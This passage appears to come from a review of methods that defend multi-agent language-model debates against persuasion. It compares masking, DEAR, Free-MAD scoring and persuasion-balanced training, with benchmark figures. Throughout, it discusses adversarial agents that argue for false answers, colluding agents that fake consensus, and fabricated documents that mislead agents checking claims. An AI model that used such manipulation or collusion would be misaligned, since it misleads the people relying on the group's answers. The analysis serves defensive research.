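| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
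| QwQ-32B | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On MATH, a harder set of maths problems, masking by perplexity raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 71.2% to 80.2%, while voting reached 82.0%. The same masking lowered QwQ-32B from 79.2% to 75.0%. The 6.6-point gains the paper reports on AIME amount to two questions out of 30.

Masking also seems to work worst on hard questions, where agents most need it. When Qwen2.5-7B labelled the messages, it caught every wrong one on 71.4% of GSM8K questions, but on only 6.6% of the harder MMLU-Pro questions. A model that doesn't know the answer will often struggle to identify which of its peers' answers is right. *Group Perspective Matters* points out a different weakness in perplexity, which measures how fluent a text is, not whether it is correct. The program could therefore keep a fluent falsehood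 and remove a clumsy correction.

Tian and colleagues didn't count harmful and beneficial switches or include an adversarial agent. Labelling messages usually took 13% to 41% more tokens than ordinary debate, while masking by perplexity took about 30% fewer. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) retested both versions on three models and found neither consistently better. Its own method draws on stored experience from earlier problems and weights answers by confidence. This method beat both versions on average, but with Llama-3.3-70B it was only 1.5 points ahead of ordinary debate.

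### Choosing which agents influence which

*Group Perspective Matters* proposes a method called DEAR, which uses information about the whole group to decide what each agent reads. After each round, a program measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small trained controller then chooses which peers each agent will read next, and a second one sets how much randomness goes into the agent's next response. Training rewards both controllers when the final answer is correct and leaves the language models unchanged.

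The program also turns the similarities into a measure of uncertainty. For agent $i$ in a group of $V$ agents, where $e_{ij}$ is its similarity to agent $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}}$$

In a group of three, an agent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to its peers has an uncertainty of 3 / 4.2, or 71%. If both similarities were 0.9, it would be 3 / 4.8, or 62.5%. Agreement lowers uncertainty whether or not the agents are right, so three agents with the same misconception can have the same uncertainty as three with the same correct answer, and colluding agents could appear to have reached a reliable consensus.

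The controllers also receive each agent's identity, so they could learn to favour one that was usually right in training. Favouring that agent would offer little protection if an attacker later took it over.

The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods and lower token use on a mixture of maths and other questions, although the controllers first have to be trained. Its harmful conformity rate measures how often correct minorities give in. A low rate could mean that agents have become better at judging arguments, or just that they are less influenced by each other.

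### Scoring the whole debate

An ordinary vote uses only the final answers, so it ignores any support an answer lost along the way. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, score every answer given during the debate instead. An answer starts with 20 points for each agent that gives it. After one round of debate, it gains 10 points for each agent that keeps it and 15 for each that switches to it, and loses 12.5 for each that abandons it. (Later rounds count for less.)

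Suppose four of five agents start with answer A and one with B, and two then switch from A to B. A vote would choose B by three to two. The scores are

$$A: 4 \times 20 - 2 \times 12.5 + 2 \times 10 = 75$$

$$B: 1 \times 20 + 2 \times 15 + 1 \times 10 = 60$$

so the system answers A. This prevents a collapse if A is correct and loses a correction if B is, and nothing in the score distinguishes the two cases. An agent that keeps its answer adds 30 points to it, while an agent that switches shifts the balance only 7.5 points towards its new answer. With one round of debate, the score is mostly a way of giving first answers more weight.

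Free-MAD also has a cautious prompt, which warns agents that some peers may be adversarial and tells them to switch only if their own answer is clearly wrong. Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the score separately and together. These are the average accuracies after one round:

| | Vote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 54.06% | 61.41% |
| Cautious prompt | 55.73% | 64.43% |

The score added 7 to 9 points, and the prompt added 2 to 3. Some of the gain from scoring may just come from breaking ties. On most of the question sets, each group had four agents from a weak model and a much stronger one, so two-against-two splits were probably common. The comparison also leaves out the stronger model working alone, which might have done as well as the group.

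The cautious prompt made weaker models keep faulty reasoning on one set of maths problems, and it worked less well than the ordinary prompt on the logic and knowledge questions. The average accuracies don't show how many corrections either change prevented.

*Free-MAD* tested security by stopping some agents from receiving their peers' messages. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points when answers were chosen by voting, but held steady or rose slightly when they were chosen by scoring. This shows resistance to lost messages, not to misleading arguments, because an agent can't be misled by a message it never receives. The method's main practical advantage is efficiency, since one round matched or beat two rounds of ordinary debate.

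### Training on both kinds of persuasion

In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to teach models when to yield to an argument. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, starts with two small models discussing trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the program generates several alternative replies, so the conversation branches. A reply scores one point if it contains the right answer, plus all the points scored by the replies that follow from it. A reply that gives no answer can therefore still score well if it leads the discussion to the right one.

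A model then learns to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. The training data contains equal amounts of resisting and accepting, because examples of resisting were otherwise more common. The table shows the effect on their two-sided test:

| Model | Correct answers kept | Good corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.3% → 53.0% | 65.6% → 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% → 61.7% | 59.2% → 60.2% |
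| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.5% → 80.4% | 61.5% → 68.7% |

Training these models only to resist bad arguments removed most of their willingness to accept corrections. Balanced training reduced Mistral's willingness by only about 6 points. Both Llama models became better at resisting bad arguments and accepting corrections, though the smaller one improved only slightly at accepting corrections.

Another test of this defence had a speaker argue for a false claim over several turns. The 70B model adopted the claim 60.8% of the time before training and 22.7% of the time afterwards. Training only to resist lowered the rate further, to 15.1%, but that version also rejects nearly all corrections. A researcher who tested only bad arguments would have missed this flaw and chosen that version.

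The benefits carried over to discussions between models. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B one, balanced training raised the team's average accuracy on trivia questions from 71.7% to 74.2%. Before training, accuracy could drop by 8.7 points depending on which model spoke first. Training removed most of this effect.

An analysis of when a trained Llama-3.1-8B model switched answers found that the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the alternative were enough to predict about 96% of its decisions. After accounting for these probabilities, whether the alternative was correct made no significant difference. The model therefore seems to have learned to pick whichever answer it gives the higher probability. This works as long as those answers tend to be right, but the model could still accept a falsehood if it gives the falsehood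 a higher probability than the truth.

Balanced training requires access to the model's weights and questions with known answers, so users of a closed model can't apply it themselves. It may take fairly little compute, since conversations between 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were enough to improve the 70B model. More recently, *Persuasion from Within* trained honest agents against attacks inside a debate and largely removed the effect of a strong adversarial agent.

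### Checking claims against outside evidence

None of these defences gives agents new facts about the question they are debating. Looking up or recalculating a disputed claim could, and might separate good arguments from bad ones when agents can't tell them apart by plausibility. Li and colleagues' debates were closed-book, and they say their evidence doesn't cover retrieval or tool use, so their study can't show how many collapses or corrections such checks would prevent.

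Checks help more with some claims than with others. A calculator would have caught the miscounted rubies in the debate that Du and colleagues printed, however confident the agent was. A search can show which film tops the box-office table, as it did for the honest agents in *MADBench*. It is much harder to look up whether a character in a story lacked compassion.

A misleading argument can also pass a check. The quotation check in Khan and colleagues' experiment ruled out invented quotes but not selective ones. A fact-checker would also have passed most of the strategically framed speeches in Liu and colleagues' detective debates. To catch strategic framing, a checker would have to look for relevant evidence that the argument left out.

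The evidence also has to come from a source the attacker can't tamper with. An agent that checks a claim against fabricated documents, like those in *MADBench*, may find false support and become more confident in a wrong answer.

Even when the evidence is good, it matters how a system uses it. A system that blocked every change of answer lacking outside support would also block corrections whose evidence is hard to find. On debates like those in Li and colleagues' study, this rule would help only if it blocked changes from right to wrong answers at more than 3.2 times the rate at which it blocked corrections. A fairer rule would check the agent's current answer as well as the proposed one, so that a wrong answer has no advantage just because it came first.
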